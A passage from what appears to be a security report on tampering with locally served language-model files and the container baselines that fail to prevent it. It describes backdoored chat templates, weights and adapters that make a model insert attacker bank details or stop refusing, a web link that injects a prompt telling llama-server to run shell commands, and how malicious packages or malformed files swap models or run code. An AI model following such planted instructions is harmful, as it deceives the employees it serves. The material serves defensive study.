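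Red Hat also warns about vLLM's option to load adapters while the server is running, though it recommends its own security products as the remedy. An attacker could load a harmful adapter, use it and remove it with three requests. But vLLM lists a newly loaded adapter as a separate model, so employees who keep using the base model are unaffected. To affect employees, the attacker would have to change an adapter they already use or make the chat interface select the new one.

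llama-server loads only the adapters named in its start-up options, so an extra adapter in the models directory does nothing by itself. The danger is greater for a company that already loads its own adapter from a shared volume. An intruder can replace that small file much faster than a whole model, and the company may have the only good copy.

### Files that run as code

The changes described so far affect what the model writes. Some model files can also run ordinary program code, and an attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about language models.

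Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the best-known example of a format that can run code when a file is loaded. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other Python functions, so an attacker who writes the file can choose commands to run on the machine that loads it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally stored weights in this format. Recent versions restrict by default what a weight file can call, but older versions and programs that turn the restriction off remain exposed.

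The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and descriptions of them, so loading it does not run code from the file. GGUF weights are also plain data. Downloading a model in one of these formats does not fully protect a shared directory, however, because if the server accepts both safetensors and pickle, an intruder may be able to replace a safetensors file with a pickle file, which can run code when loaded.

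Before version 0.2.72, llama-cpp-python, the Python bindings for llama.cpp, ran chat templates without a sandbox, so a hostile template could also execute commands on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). Fogel and colleagues point out that the fix does not stop the template backdoors, because those use only the ordinary conditions and text functions that every template needs.

Some model directories also include Python files, which developers add when the standard software does not yet support a model's design. Hugging Face's library normally runs such files only if the user explicitly agrees to trust them. Docker Model Runner reportedly had a flaw, CVE-2026-5843, that let a Python file in the model directory run on the host.

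An intruder who controls only a notebook container may be able to write to the model directory and nothing else outside that container. If a program on the host loads a model from that directory and runs a Python file the intruder put there, the intruder's code runs on the host with that program's permissions. It could then read the user's documents or alter other software. The file stays in the directory, so the code runs again whenever the program loads the model.

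### Malformed files that exploit the loader

A file format that contains only data can still be dangerous if the program that loads it has a bug. A GGUF loader, for example, uses the tensor counts, sizes and offsets in the file to reserve memory and copy data. If the loader doesn't check these values properly, an attacker who changes them can make it write outside the memory it reserved.

Arithmetic overflow is a common cause of memory corruption. Suppose a program stores sizes in a 32-bit number, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. A model file gives the dimensions of a tensor as 65,536 by 65,537, which makes 4,295,032,832 entries. That exceeds the limit, so the count wraps around and the program stores 65,536. If each entry takes one byte, the program reserves 64 kilobytes and may then try to copy four gigabytes into that space. The program usually crashes, but an attacker who controls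 what it overwrites can sometimes make it run code.

*LIMA*, by Sen, Longoria and Liu, collects 60 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI. It attributes 42 percent, or about 25, to the way these programs load model files. Including unsafe deserialization, the type of problem that pickle causes, raises the share to 53 percent. The effect of an attack also depends on the programming language. The same false numbers in a model file that corrupt memory in llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++, cause Ollama's Go code to stop with an error.

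The researchers also built a tool that creates malformed files from known patterns and tests them on running servers. In the latest stable versions of the four programs, it found 13 disclosed vulnerabilities that were still open and 7 that nobody had reported.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) got a very different result in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, a study of prompt privacy. They fuzzed a GGUF loader with AFL++, a program that automatically alters input files and watches for crashes. In 24 hours and more than 12 million runs, they found no crashes or memory errors, and the loader accepted no malformed files.

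The two results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Sen and colleagues counted vulnerabilities across many versions of four programs, including a good number that developers had already fixed. Their count of loading problems also includes flaws outside the GGUF parser, such as a download that writes to the wrong path. A parser can therefore be in good condition today even if it accounted for many of the vulnerabilities counted.

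The methods also find different bugs. A fuzzer mostly makes small changes and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. Some bugs appear only when several numbers in the file are wrong in a particular combination, which a day of fuzzing may never produce. Sen and colleagues started from combinations that had caused trouble before. Ibrahim and colleagues limit their claim to the program behaviour their test explored.

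Together, the studies suggest that simple errors in GGUF parsing have become harder to find, but that the wider software that loads and manages models still has exploitable flaws. A test that finds no flaws in a newer version is little evidence that an older version still in use is safe.

An intruder on the example server could use a loader flaw to get from the notebook into the inference server's container. The intruder would replace the model with a malformed file and wait for llama-server to load it. The attack would have to fit the installed version, and a failed attempt would probably leave the employees without a working model. Flaws that only crash the server give the intruder little, since anyone who can replace the model file can already make it unusable.

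### Comparing the changes

Template changes have the strongest evidence behind them and are among the easiest to make, so they are probably the best choice for an attacker who wants to influence answers without being noticed. Weight backdoors are harder to build and less predictable. An attacker who can get a file to run as code has little reason to use either. The skill ratings in the table are estimates based on what each demonstration required.

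| Change | Effect | Skill needed | What users may notice | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Hidden instructions, always or after a trigger | Low | Little without the trigger; plausible errors with it | Remains |
| Tokenizer | Different text for chosen tokens | Low | Odd wording wherever those tokens appear | Remains |
| Weights, simple edit | Forced words or a broken model | Low to moderate | Usually obvious | Remains |
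| Weights, backdoor | Chosen text after a trigger | High, with a GPU | Almost nothing in Phi-2; severe damage in Phi-4-mini | Remains |
| Built-in memory (BadEngram) | No refusals after a trigger | High, with a data-centre GPU | Little on ordinary questions | Remains |
| Adapter | New behaviour, including misuse of tools | Moderate, with a gaming GPU | Unclear from four prompts | Remains if the server loads that adapter at start-up |
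| Pickle or Python file | The attacker's program runs with the loading program's permissions | Low to moderate | Possibly nothing | Runs again at each load |
| Malformed file | A crash, or code execution if the loader has a suitable flaw | Low for a crash, high for code execution | A crash is obvious; successful code execution may not be | Repeats at each load until someone replaces the file or fixes the flaw |

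## What access an attacker needs

The danger added by a writable model file depends on what the attacker can already do. The table compares five starting positions, from an outsider with no account to someone who controls the whole machine. The restart column applies to llama-server in every row except the first.

| Starting position | What must already be true | What the attacker can change | Is a restart needed? | What the attacker gains |
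|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page or network client | A management interface accepts its requests without a login | Whatever the interface offers; in Ollama, templates, system prompts and whole models | No, in Ollama | Lasting influence over a model without any account |
| Code in a container that shares the volume | The mount is writable, and permissions let the code's UID edit or replace files | Models in the volume | Not for edits to mapped weights; otherwise yes | Influence over people who use another container |
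| Another account on the host | The group or everyone can write to the file or its directory, and the account can reach it | Models in that directory | Same as above | Influence over another user's model, and sometimes that user's permissions |
| Process running as the file's owner | The attacker's code runs under the owner's UID | All the owner's models and their permission bits | Same as above, but the process can often restart the server itself | Mainly persistence and concealment |
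| Host root, or control of Docker | The attacker is root or can give Docker orders | Everything on the machine | The attacker can restart anything | Almost nothing new |

### An unprotected management interface

Ollama's local API does not require authentication, according to its documentation, so who can use it depends on how the operator sets up the network. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a study of exposed servers, notes that Google Cloud documents how to run Ollama on its service, and that Amazon and DigitalOcean offer quick installations that include Open WebUI. An attacker can also reach a laptop through a web page, as the NemoClaw attack showed.

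Updating Ollama does not add the missing login. In September 2026, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) still described Ollama as having no authentication by default. The public record of the problem, GCVE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025), could mislead an operator because it describes an "authentication bypass" in versions up to 0.12.3, which suggests that newer versions ask for a password.

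Before version 0.17.1, an outsider with this access could read Ollama's memory as well as change its models, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). The attacker uploaded a GGUF file that declared a tensor larger than the data it contained. When Ollama created a model from the file, it read past the end of the data and saved whatever came next in memory as part of the new model. The attacker then told Ollama to push that model to a registry of their own. The copied memory could contain API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations.

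llama-server with one fixed model has no comparable function for overwriting it, but a link may be enough if the operator has enabled the built-in tools. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, reported that the server's own chat page accepts a first message from the link that opens it and sends that message automatically. An attacker could use the message to tell the model to run a shell command, which would have llama-server's access to the models volume. The page asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack needs a careless click or a user who has turned confirmation off. An API key does not help if the user's browser already has it.

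### A compromised package on the example server

Docker's security guide says that processes in one container cannot see or affect processes in another, but it warns that the default mounts and capabilities "may provide incomplete isolation". On the example server, the shared volume lets an intruder in one container affect people who use another.

Suppose the developer installs a Python package in the notebook to help convert models, and somebody has hidden malicious code in its latest version, as happened to Ultralytics in 2024. The code runs in the notebook container as UID 1000. It can read the developer's work and any passwords stored there, but it cannot see llama-server's processes or open the chat interface's own storage, which holds the employees' conversations.

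The package can, however, reach the models volume, where it can replace the GGUF file but not edit it. It writes a second copy of the model with a few extra lines in the chat template, moves the original out of the way and gives the copy the original's name. This needs several gigabytes of free disk space and perhaps a minute. A directory listing would then show UID 1000 as the file's owner instead of root.

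llama-server goes on using the old file. The package has no permission to restart it, but the next upgrade or power cut will do so. The package may also be able to shorten the wait, because Compose puts the three containers on one network and, as Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* points out, llama-server's interface commonly runs without authentication. Debian (2026) reproduces the record of a flaw, CVE-2026-21869, that let anyone who could send the server a request crash it by entering a negative number in one field. If Docker is set to restart a crashed container, llama-server comes back with the altered model.

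Some configurations reload models without a restart. llama-server can be set to unload the model after a period without requests, so on the example server the first question on Monday morning could load the altered file. *Llama-Server Router Mode* describes a setup where one llama-server switches between models as clients request them. A package that can send requests might then cause the reload itself by requesting a different model, so that the server loads the altered one the next time a client requests it.

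From then on, every message from the chat interface passes through the altered template. When an employee asks for help with an invoice, a hidden instruction could tell the model to insert the attacker's bank details. The employee sees what looks like an ordinary answer in the chat interface. If the package waited for the restart, it didn't need to enter the inference container or the chat interface, or exploit a flaw in llama-server.

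A template only produces text, so it cannot itself send the employees' conversations to the attacker. The attacker could use it to instruct the model to put part of a conversation into a web address, but the text would leave the company only if an employee opened the link or the chat interface loaded it automatically, for example as an image.

Weeks later, the developer may read that the package was malicious, delete the notebook container and build a clean one. This removes the package but leaves the altered model in the volume, and nobody has a particular reason to connect the model with a Python package.

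### Another account on the same machine

A research group that shares a workstation is a more likely victim than the example server, whose named volume keeps other host accounts away from its models. The group's members keep their models in a common directory and give the whole group write permission so that any member can add one. An attacker who guesses one member's password can change the models that the others use.

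The attacker may also gain the colleague's permissions. Code in a pickle file runs with the permissions of whoever loads it, and a malformed GGUF file can do the same if the loader has a suitable flaw. Intruder, a security company, lists one such flaw that llama.cpp fixed in build b8146. A miscalculated size, in code that the fix for an earlier, similar bug had missed, let a file write at least 528 bytes beyond the memory reserved for it. The flaw is rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, assuming that another person must do something, such as open the file. Colleagues who share a models directory do this as part of their normal work. If one of them runs the inference server as root, an attacker with an ordinary account could gain control of the machine.

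### A process running as the file's owner

Coding agents and ComfyUI extensions often run under the account that owns the downloaded models, so they can change those models even if nobody has loosened the permissions.

If the developer also runs the inference server from that account, the program has simpler ways to interfere than altering the model. It can restart the server with different options, change the chat program's settings, or read saved conversations. Altering the model gives it little additional power, but the change may last longer and be harder to find. Antivirus software mainly scans for harmful programs, and an altered template is a small piece of text in a very large data file. People also tend to keep large downloads, so the developer may copy the altered file to a new computer.

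Write access to a model file matters more when people other than its owner use the model. If a developer's account owns a model file on a bind mount and twenty colleagues rely on a server that loads it, a malicious extension running under that account can change the answers the colleagues get as well.

### Why control of Docker equals host root

On an ordinary Linux installation, anyone who can control the Docker daemon has as much power over the host as root. The daemon runs as root, and its users can ask it to mount any host directory in a new container. Docker's guide gives the example of a container with unrestricted access to the host's entire file system. A user who starts this container as root can change any file, including the model, the inference server and the list of user accounts. Docker therefore advises letting only trusted users control the daemon.

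People may have this power without realizing it. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon* explains that membership of the `docker` group is enough to grant it. Developers commonly join that group to avoid entering an administrator's password for every Docker command. If the developer's account on the example server is in the group, anyone who takes over the account effectively has root.

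A container can also have this power if the Docker socket, the file through which programs send commands to the daemon, is mounted inside it. Operators do this for some container management tools that need the socket to work. If the notebook had access to the socket, making its models mount read-only would give little protection, because an intruder could tell Docker to start another container with a writable models mount.

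Rootless Docker is an exception, because control of its daemon gives an attacker only an ordinary user's permissions.

*Well That Escalated Quickly* (Cherny, 2017) described an attack that took control of Docker after a developer opened a malicious web page. The page could use only some of Docker's functions at first, but these were enough to run code, which then launched a second attack that gained full control of the Docker daemon. Docker had already replaced its original local network port with a socket file, partly because web pages could send requests to the port. Ollama still listens on a local port, which the NemoClaw attack exploited.

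### Has someone who can write the file already won?

Many security engineers would object that an attacker who can write to files the server trusts has already broken in, and that altering the model is only one of many things the attacker could do next.

The objection holds for an attacker with root on the host, who could harm the same people in all the same ways without touching the model file. It mostly holds for the file's owner too, at least when the owner also runs the server. Changing the file gives such an attacker some persistence and concealment, which make the attack harder to clean up but don't change whom it can harm.

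For the intruder in the notebook, however, write access to the model file extends the attack to the users of another container. Without the shared volume, the malicious package could steal the developer's work but could not change what twenty employees read in the chat interface. Write access also lets the attacker with an account on the shared workstation affect the colleagues' servers, which the account otherwise has no authority over.

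The company gave the notebook write access only to save disk space and let the developer store converted models. It never decided that a notebook package should be able to control the employees' answers, so a package that does this crosses a boundary even though the company granted the write access. That the company granted it is a good reason for the company to fix the problem, since no patch to llama.cpp can make a Docker mount read-only.

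An attacker can also use the notebook to attack llama-server over the network. According to the record of CVE-2026-21869, the flaw might let an attacker run code as well as crash the server. A writable volume adds less to what an attacker can do on a server with such a flaw, but the mount stays writable even after an update fixes the flaw.

A flaw that requires write access can still be registered as a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) describes a llama.cpp flaw that requires write access to the directory where the server saves conversation state. A crafted file there made the server read memory it should not have read. The flaw received a CVE number and a medium score of 6.3. This is a single case, but the same reasoning applies to a models directory, because permission to write a file does not include permission to read the server's memory or decide what output its users receive.

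### What llama.cpp counts as a vulnerability

llama.cpp's security policy makes operators responsible for isolation, and tells them to run untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine. The same advice was in the llama.cpp policy that Debian packaged before the project revised it in January 2026.

This advice mainly protects the machine from a harmful model. The company with the example server follows it by running llama-server in a container, but its model is still exposed to the other programs on the machine.

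The older policy asked people to report any security vulnerability privately, apart from the topics in its secure-use advice. On 11 January 2026 the project accepted two changes. ngxson (2026), in *security*, narrowed what it considers a vulnerability, and a second change spelled out the exceptions for llama-server. The revised policy covers the core library, the ggml code that does the calculations and reads GGUF files, the Python tools for GGUF, and llama-server itself. For llama-server it excludes:

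- the web interface;
- experimental features;
- features that the project does not recommend for untrusted environments, such as router mode and MCP;
- bugs that can lead to denial of service, for example by crashing the server.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. In the discussion of the second change, ngxson explained that llama-server's planned MCP support would start local programs, which is unsafe on a public server. The maintainers intended MCP and router mode for people who use llama-server much like a desktop program. ngxson did not want every MCP problem reported as a vulnerability and thought the policy should cover only servers on a public network. CVE-2026-21869 would still count as a vulnerability under that policy.

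The policy advises operators not to use llama-server on an untrusted network, yet its maintainers want to concentrate on flaws that matter there. Private servers shared by several colleagues, where writable volumes are a problem, get less attention. This is a sensible choice for volunteers with limited time, since one flaw in a public server can affect many strangers. In the same discussion, another contributor wanted llama-server to accept only local connections by default, and ngxson suggested requiring an API key for anything wider. Either measure would help against outsiders, but a notebook with write access could still replace a model file.

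The revised policy still covers GGUF files that corrupt the server's memory, but not valid GGUF files with altered templates, because llama.cpp works as designed when it loads them. The policy also excludes crashes, which matters on a machine like the example server, where a crash can cause the server to load a file that an attacker has replaced.

The project normally asks for at least 90 days to fix a vulnerability before anyone publishes it, but it wants people to report excluded problems as public issues. Corona reported the malicious link flaw this way in July 2026. Operators who had enabled the tools therefore couldn't learn of the flaw before potential attackers could, and they had to follow the project's issue list to learn of it at all.

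### What attackers have actually done

Attackers regularly use open management interfaces. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a campaign from October 2025 to January 2026 that sent Ollama servers false registry addresses to make them connect to the attackers' machines. GreyNoise counted 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports similar tests over three weeks in spring 2026. If a server responds, the attacker may be able to send requests through it to other machines on the private network.

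On 19 December 2025, midway through the first campaign, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of Ollama's missing login. The same assessment, which GCVE reproduces, rated the possible impact as total and an attack as easy to automate. CISA may not have known of the campaign, or may not have counted it because the attackers were not trying to change models.

Elzer and colleagues ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Most requests came from automated programs looking for servers and listing their models, and half of the addresses sent no more than two or three requests. Some visitors misused the model-management functions, tried to reach files outside the model directory, or sent commands to install cryptocurrency miners. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*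 (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

These attackers wanted computing power, passwords or a way into the network. None of these reports describes a real attack that changed a model to mislead its users. The NemoClaw demonstration, which the researchers ran on their own machines, comes closest.

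The evidence for attacks through a shared volume is thinner. Malicious packages and notebook break-ins have happened, and Bednarski showed that one process can change a model that another is running. But his post does not describe a test between two containers, and the full path from a notebook package to the chat interface's users is inferred from how Docker, Linux and llama-server work. The attack from another account on the host is also an inference. Criminals have run code as the owner of model files, for example through the malicious ComfyUI extension, but they are only known to have stolen passwords. Cherny's attack using control of Docker was a demonstration, and it did not involve language models.

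Part of this imbalance arises because researchers have used decoys and internet scans, which record network requests and so would miss a notebook that replaces a file on a shared volume. Still, the attackers researchers have observed could get what they wanted without altering a model, so model tampering may well be rare so far.

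## How development settings compare with production security baselines

Several organisations publish security baselines (lists of minimum settings or controls) for containers, and some have begun writing them for AI systems. The example server breaks many of their rules. For instance, its chat interface runs as root, and nobody logs changes to the models. But a company could follow most of the container rules and still let an intruder in the notebook replace the model, because most of these rules are meant to stop a container from damaging the host.

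### Who publishes the baselines and whom they bind

NIST (2017) finalized its *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190) in September 2017. NIST's record listed no later revision as of March 2026, so the guide is older than llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM, which all appeared in 2023. NIST writes such guides for US federal agencies, and private companies can choose whether to follow them.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, publishes the CIS Docker Benchmark, a numbered list of settings that volunteers agree on. Version 1.8.0, released in the summer of 2025, covers Docker Server 28 and updates 27 recommendations (CIS, 2025). It was still the current version on the CIS download page in July 2026. The benchmark is voluntary, but Docker's *CIS Benchmark* notes that some regulations and contracts refer to CIS controls. A small company might therefore first see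 the benchmark in a questionnaire from a large customer.

The Pod Security Standards apply to Kubernetes, software that runs containers across several machines and groups them into units called pods. Of the three levels, Privileged allows everything, Baseline blocks the best-known ways for a container to take over its host, and Restricted adds stricter rules. Kubernetes can refuse pods that break a level's rules, but only after an administrator has chosen a level. The example server uses Compose, so the standards and their enforcement don't apply to it.

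US military systems must meet the requirements of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA's *Container Platform Security Requirements Guide* (2025) prohibits container platforms from giving containers privileged execution by default, and classifies root as a privileged user. An assessor checks whether the platform blocks containers that request more privileges than they need.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is the baseline that best fits the example server. The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it in April 2024 for organisations that run AI systems developed by somebody else. Its advice has headings instead of numbered clauses and no legal force.

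The company with the example server probably doesn't have to follow any of these documents unless it has a government customer or a contract that requires it to.

### Rules that protect the host

The CIS benchmark's main rule on mounts is item 5.6. Tenable's *5.6 Ensure sensitive host system directories are not mounted on containers* reproduces it from version 1.7.0. It tells operators not to mount sensitive host directories in containers, especially in read-write mode, and gives nine examples:

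- `/`
- `/boot`
- `/dev`
- `/etc`
- `/lib`
- `/lib64`
- `/proc`
- `/sys`
- `/usr`

These directories hold the operating system, and they don't include model folders such as `/srv/models` or the Hugging Face cache in a user's home directory. Ollama's Linux installation is an exception. It normally keeps models under `/usr/share/ollama`, so a strict assessor might object to a container that mounts them, although the same models in `/srv` would pass.

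In Tenable's copy of item 5.6 from version 1.6.0, CIS mentions Docker's writable default as background but does not ask operators to change it for ordinary data.

Item 5.13 of version 1.6.0 requires a read-only root filesystem, so the container cannot write to the files that came with its image. This makes it harder for an intruder to install tools or alter the server program. The container still needs somewhere to save its data, and Tenable's *5.13 Ensure that the container's root filesystem is mounted as read only* contains sample commands that attach a data volume. One of them marks the volume `rw`. An operator could copy that pattern, store the models in the volume and comply with item 5.13 while leaving the models writable.

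NIST's guide has a similar gap. Clause 4.5.5, on tampering with the host's files, recommends giving containers the fewest file permissions they need and says they should very rarely mount the host's own directories. Under the same clause, data that has to persist belongs in dedicated storage volumes. A named volume for models fits that description, so the example server's arrangement looks like what NIST recommends. The advice on permissions would rule out the notebook's write access to the production model, but only if the person applying it thinks the model needs protection from the notebook.

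Cloud companies give stronger advice on mount modes. AWS's *Restrict mounting host filesystems* recommends keeping containers away from the host's filesystem unless they strictly need it, and enforcing read-only mounts where they do. Microsoft's *Restrict file and directory permissions* recommends read-only mode "if possible" for hostPath volumes, the Kubernetes equivalent of bind mounts. Both companies are concerned about a container taking over its host. AWS lists what a root container with a writable host mount could do, such as installing SSH keys for remote login, planting links to password files and changing the settings of the host's Kubernetes agent. Neither recommendation is aimed at a container that changes another container's data, so an operator using a named volume or a network share could easily conclude that the advice does not apply.

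The Baseline and Restricted levels of the Pod Security Standards forbid hostPath volumes. Restricted allows only certain kinds of storage, including the persistent volume claim, which is a pod's request for lasting storage. Restricted doesn't limit how many pods may write to that storage, so three pods could share a writable models volume and all comply with Restricted.

### Rules on users, networks and logs

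Item 4.1 of the CIS benchmark, as listed in Tenable's *CIS Docker v1.8.0 L1 OS Linux* (2025), requires containers to run as a non-root user. The Restricted level of the Pod Security Standards requires the same. llama.cpp's server image and vLLM's default image run as root by default, so they fail both rules unless the operator changes the user.

Running as a non-root user protects the model only if that user lacks permission to change it. On the example server, the notebook runs as UID 1000, which satisfies item 4.1, but it can still replace the model because the directory's mode is 0777. The CIS rules on exact permission bits, in items 3.1 to 3.24, cover only Docker's own files. Item 3.6, for example, limits `/etc/docker` to mode 755. A scanner that follows the benchmark would therefore report mode 0777 on `/etc/docker` but not on the models directory.

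The network rules have similar limits. Item 2.2 restricts traffic between containers on Docker's default network, but Compose normally creates a separate network for its containers, so the notebook could still reach an inference server. Item 2.8 requires certificates from anyone who controls the Docker daemon over the network. This is the right kind of protection for a management interface, but the rule doesn't cover Ollama's.

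CIS also forbids mounting the Docker socket in a container, and Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* explains how to check for these mounts. This rule protects models indirectly, because anyone who controls Docker effectively has root on the host.

CIS item 1.1.5 calls for auditing `/var/lib/docker`, so that Linux records changes there. The rule is meant to track Docker's own data, but Docker keeps named volumes in that directory, so the log should also show when a program opens a model in a named volume for writing. A busy server could produce so many entries that nobody would notice one about a model. The rule doesn't cover bind-mounted models or the Hugging Face cache, which are outside the directory.

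If the company hardened the example server according to these CIS items, it would run llama-server and the chat interface as ordinary users, make their root filesystems read-only, keep the Docker socket out of every container and turn on auditing. An intruder in the notebook could still move the GGUF file aside and put an altered copy in its place. The audit log might record the swap, but someone would have to check the log to notice it.

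Clause 4.3.4 of NIST's guide would do more for this company than all of those items. It advises operators to run containers of different sensitivity on separate hosts. A notebook where a developer installs untested packages does not belong on the same host as a service that twenty employees depend on. Moving the notebook to another host protects the model only if the models volume is not mounted there as a network share. Following the clause also requires a second machine, which a small company may not want to buy for a trial.

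### Guidance that mentions model files

The container baselines cover models only as ordinary data, but *Deploying AI Systems Securely* addresses them explicitly. It advises operators to verify the origin and integrity of each artifact with checksums and digital signatures, and to store hashes of every model release securely. It also recommends keeping models, parameters and configurations under version control with suitable access restrictions, monitoring a model's configuration for unauthorised changes, and requiring authentication on any API the system exposes.

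An operator who did all this would have good protection against most of the attacks on the example server. But the advice leaves out many details, such as how often to repeat a checksum and whether a container that serves a model may also write to it. An operator could reasonably treat a chat template as part of the configuration, but one who thinks of a model only as weights might overlook it.

NIST has been working on more detailed controls. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for government systems, to a particular use. The concept paper proposed overlays for five uses, including generative AI assistants, AI agents and the development of AI systems. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile*, which applies the outcomes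 in its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. One of the profile's three parts covers securing AI systems, and the other two cover the use of AI for defence and for attack.

The underlying catalogue already contains a suitable control, SI-7, which requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. A GGUF file clearly counts as information. Federal agencies have to apply the catalogue, but NIST includes SI-7 only in its baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, so an agency that rated an internal chatbot low-impact could leave the control out. An overlay could close that gap by including SI-7 by default for model files, which would be more useful to operators than a general reminder that AI systems need integrity.

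### The settings side by side

The table compares common development settings with the rules closest to each. "Advice" means the publisher recommends the measure but cannot require it.

| Assumption | Common development setting | Closest rule | Does it cover model files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write the model | Every container that mounts the volume, and sometimes every user | NIST 4.5.5: fewest file permissions; joint guidance: access restrictions on stored models | Joint guidance names models; both are advice |
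| Mount mode | Read and write | CIS 5.6: no sensitive host directories, especially writable; AWS and Microsoft: read-only host mounts | No rule for ordinary data volumes |
| Process user | Often root | CIS 4.1 and the Restricted level: an ordinary user; DISA: no privileged execution by default | Only if the ordinary user cannot write to the model |
| Host directories | The models folder or the whole Hugging Face cache | Baseline and Restricted levels: no hostPath; NIST 4.5.5: very rarely | Yes under Kubernetes; the CIS examples omit typical model folders |
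| Access to the management interface | No login by default in Ollama | Joint guidance: authentication on exposed interfaces; CIS 2.8 covers only Docker's own interface | Yes, as advice |
| Origin checks | Ollama has them, but skips the `Host` check outside loopback | No specific rule | No |
| Logging of changes | Usually none | CIS 1.1.5: audit Docker's directory; joint guidance: watch for unauthorised changes | CIS reaches named volumes by accident; joint guidance is advice |

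These baselines omit origin checks because they are written for attackers who reach a server from another machine or a container. In the NemoClaw attack, the developer's own browser sent the requests. Standards for web applications cover such attacks in detail, but someone installing an inference server may not think of it as a web application. Authentication would have stopped the attack even without origin checks, because the malicious page had no password to send.

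### Theft in RAND's security levels

The best-known standard written specifically for model weights deals with theft. RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) for companies that train the most capable models. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should keep out. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional criminals who pick easy targets, and SL3 organised crime groups and dishonest employees. SL4 and SL5 cover attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions and state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states, as summarised in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

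Someone who steals such a model can use it without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get it back. RAND therefore has good reason to concentrate on secrecy, but secrecy matters little for the public model on the example server.

Some of RAND's advice on preventing weight theft also helps prevent tampering. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing how many people can reach them, which also leaves fewer places where someone could alter a copy. A company using a public model only has to limit who can write to the file, while a company with secret weights also has to worry about every program that can read it.

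Other measures against theft don't protect the weights from tampering. Nevo and colleagues also recommend hardening the interfaces through which people use a model, to make the weights difficult to copy out. Limiting how much data leaves the machine can slow theft, since a large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, but it doesn't stop tampering, which requires no large outbound transfer.

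An operator who asks which RAND level the example server meets will therefore not learn much about its main risk.

### Confidential inference

At the strict end of the range, the operator trusts neither the machine nor its administrators. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe a design that assumes an attacker may control every machine and network in the system, as well as the storage that holds the model. The example server, by contrast, has no defense against an attacker with root.

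The design depends on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory the hardware isolates from all other programs, including the operating system's kernel. AMD, Intel and Amazon offer this technology for CPUs, and NVIDIA's H100 extends it to a GPU. The enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running.

The model's owner encrypts the weights before storing them. When the server starts, it proceeds as follows:

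1. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights.
2. It contacts a key management system, which holds the decryption key, and sends an attestation together with a temporary public key.
3. The key management system checks the attestation. If the program is the approved one, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it back.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights in its own memory and begins to answer requests.

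An intruder with root on the host could delete the encrypted file but not read it. The in-place edit that Bednarski demonstrated would also fail, because the running weights are in memory that other programs cannot access.

#### Requirements at SL4 and SL5

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends this technology, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. The enclave must also withstand physical attacks. Its code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the encryption key must be generated inside the enclave and stay there.

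The rule about the key excludes the most convenient arrangement, which is to use a key management service from the cloud company that hosts the model. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at that company could edit the service's access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. Running a key management system on the owner's machine removes this risk, but the owner has to build it securely and connect it over an external network. Running it inside the enclave avoids the network connection, but some current enclaves have no persistent storage for keys. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key system offline except when the server needs to load the weights.

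#### Integrity inside the enclave

Even this design puts the model's secrecy ahead of its integrity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the threats as threats to the integrity of the code and the confidentiality of the data inside the enclave, and the weights count as data. The enclave runs a general loader that the operator can use with many models, so an attestation of the loader does not by itself identify the weights it has loaded.

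Encryption can fill this gap if the owner uses a method such as AES-GCM, which makes decryption fail when somebody has altered the encrypted file. But an attacker who is allowed to encrypt with the owner's key could download a public model, add a backdoor and encrypt the result. The loader would accept it unless it also checked a hash or a signature. If the weights were secret, the attacker would first have to obtain a copy to alter.

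Pattern Labs and Anthropic define the protected parameters as the weights and the architecture, which doesn't name the chat template or the tokenizer. Encrypting a whole GGUF file protects the template along with the weights, and putting the template in the enclave's image means the attestation covers it. But if the implementer leaves the template in an ordinary configuration file outside the enclave, an attacker who controls the host could add hidden instructions to it even though the weights are protected.

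The company with the example server has little reason to set up special hardware, a key system and an audited loader for confidential inference just to keep its model file secret, because anyone can download that file. Protecting employees' conversations is a better reason to consider it, since the same design can keep prompts and answers from the operator of a rented server.

### Storage defaults in Kubernetes serving tools

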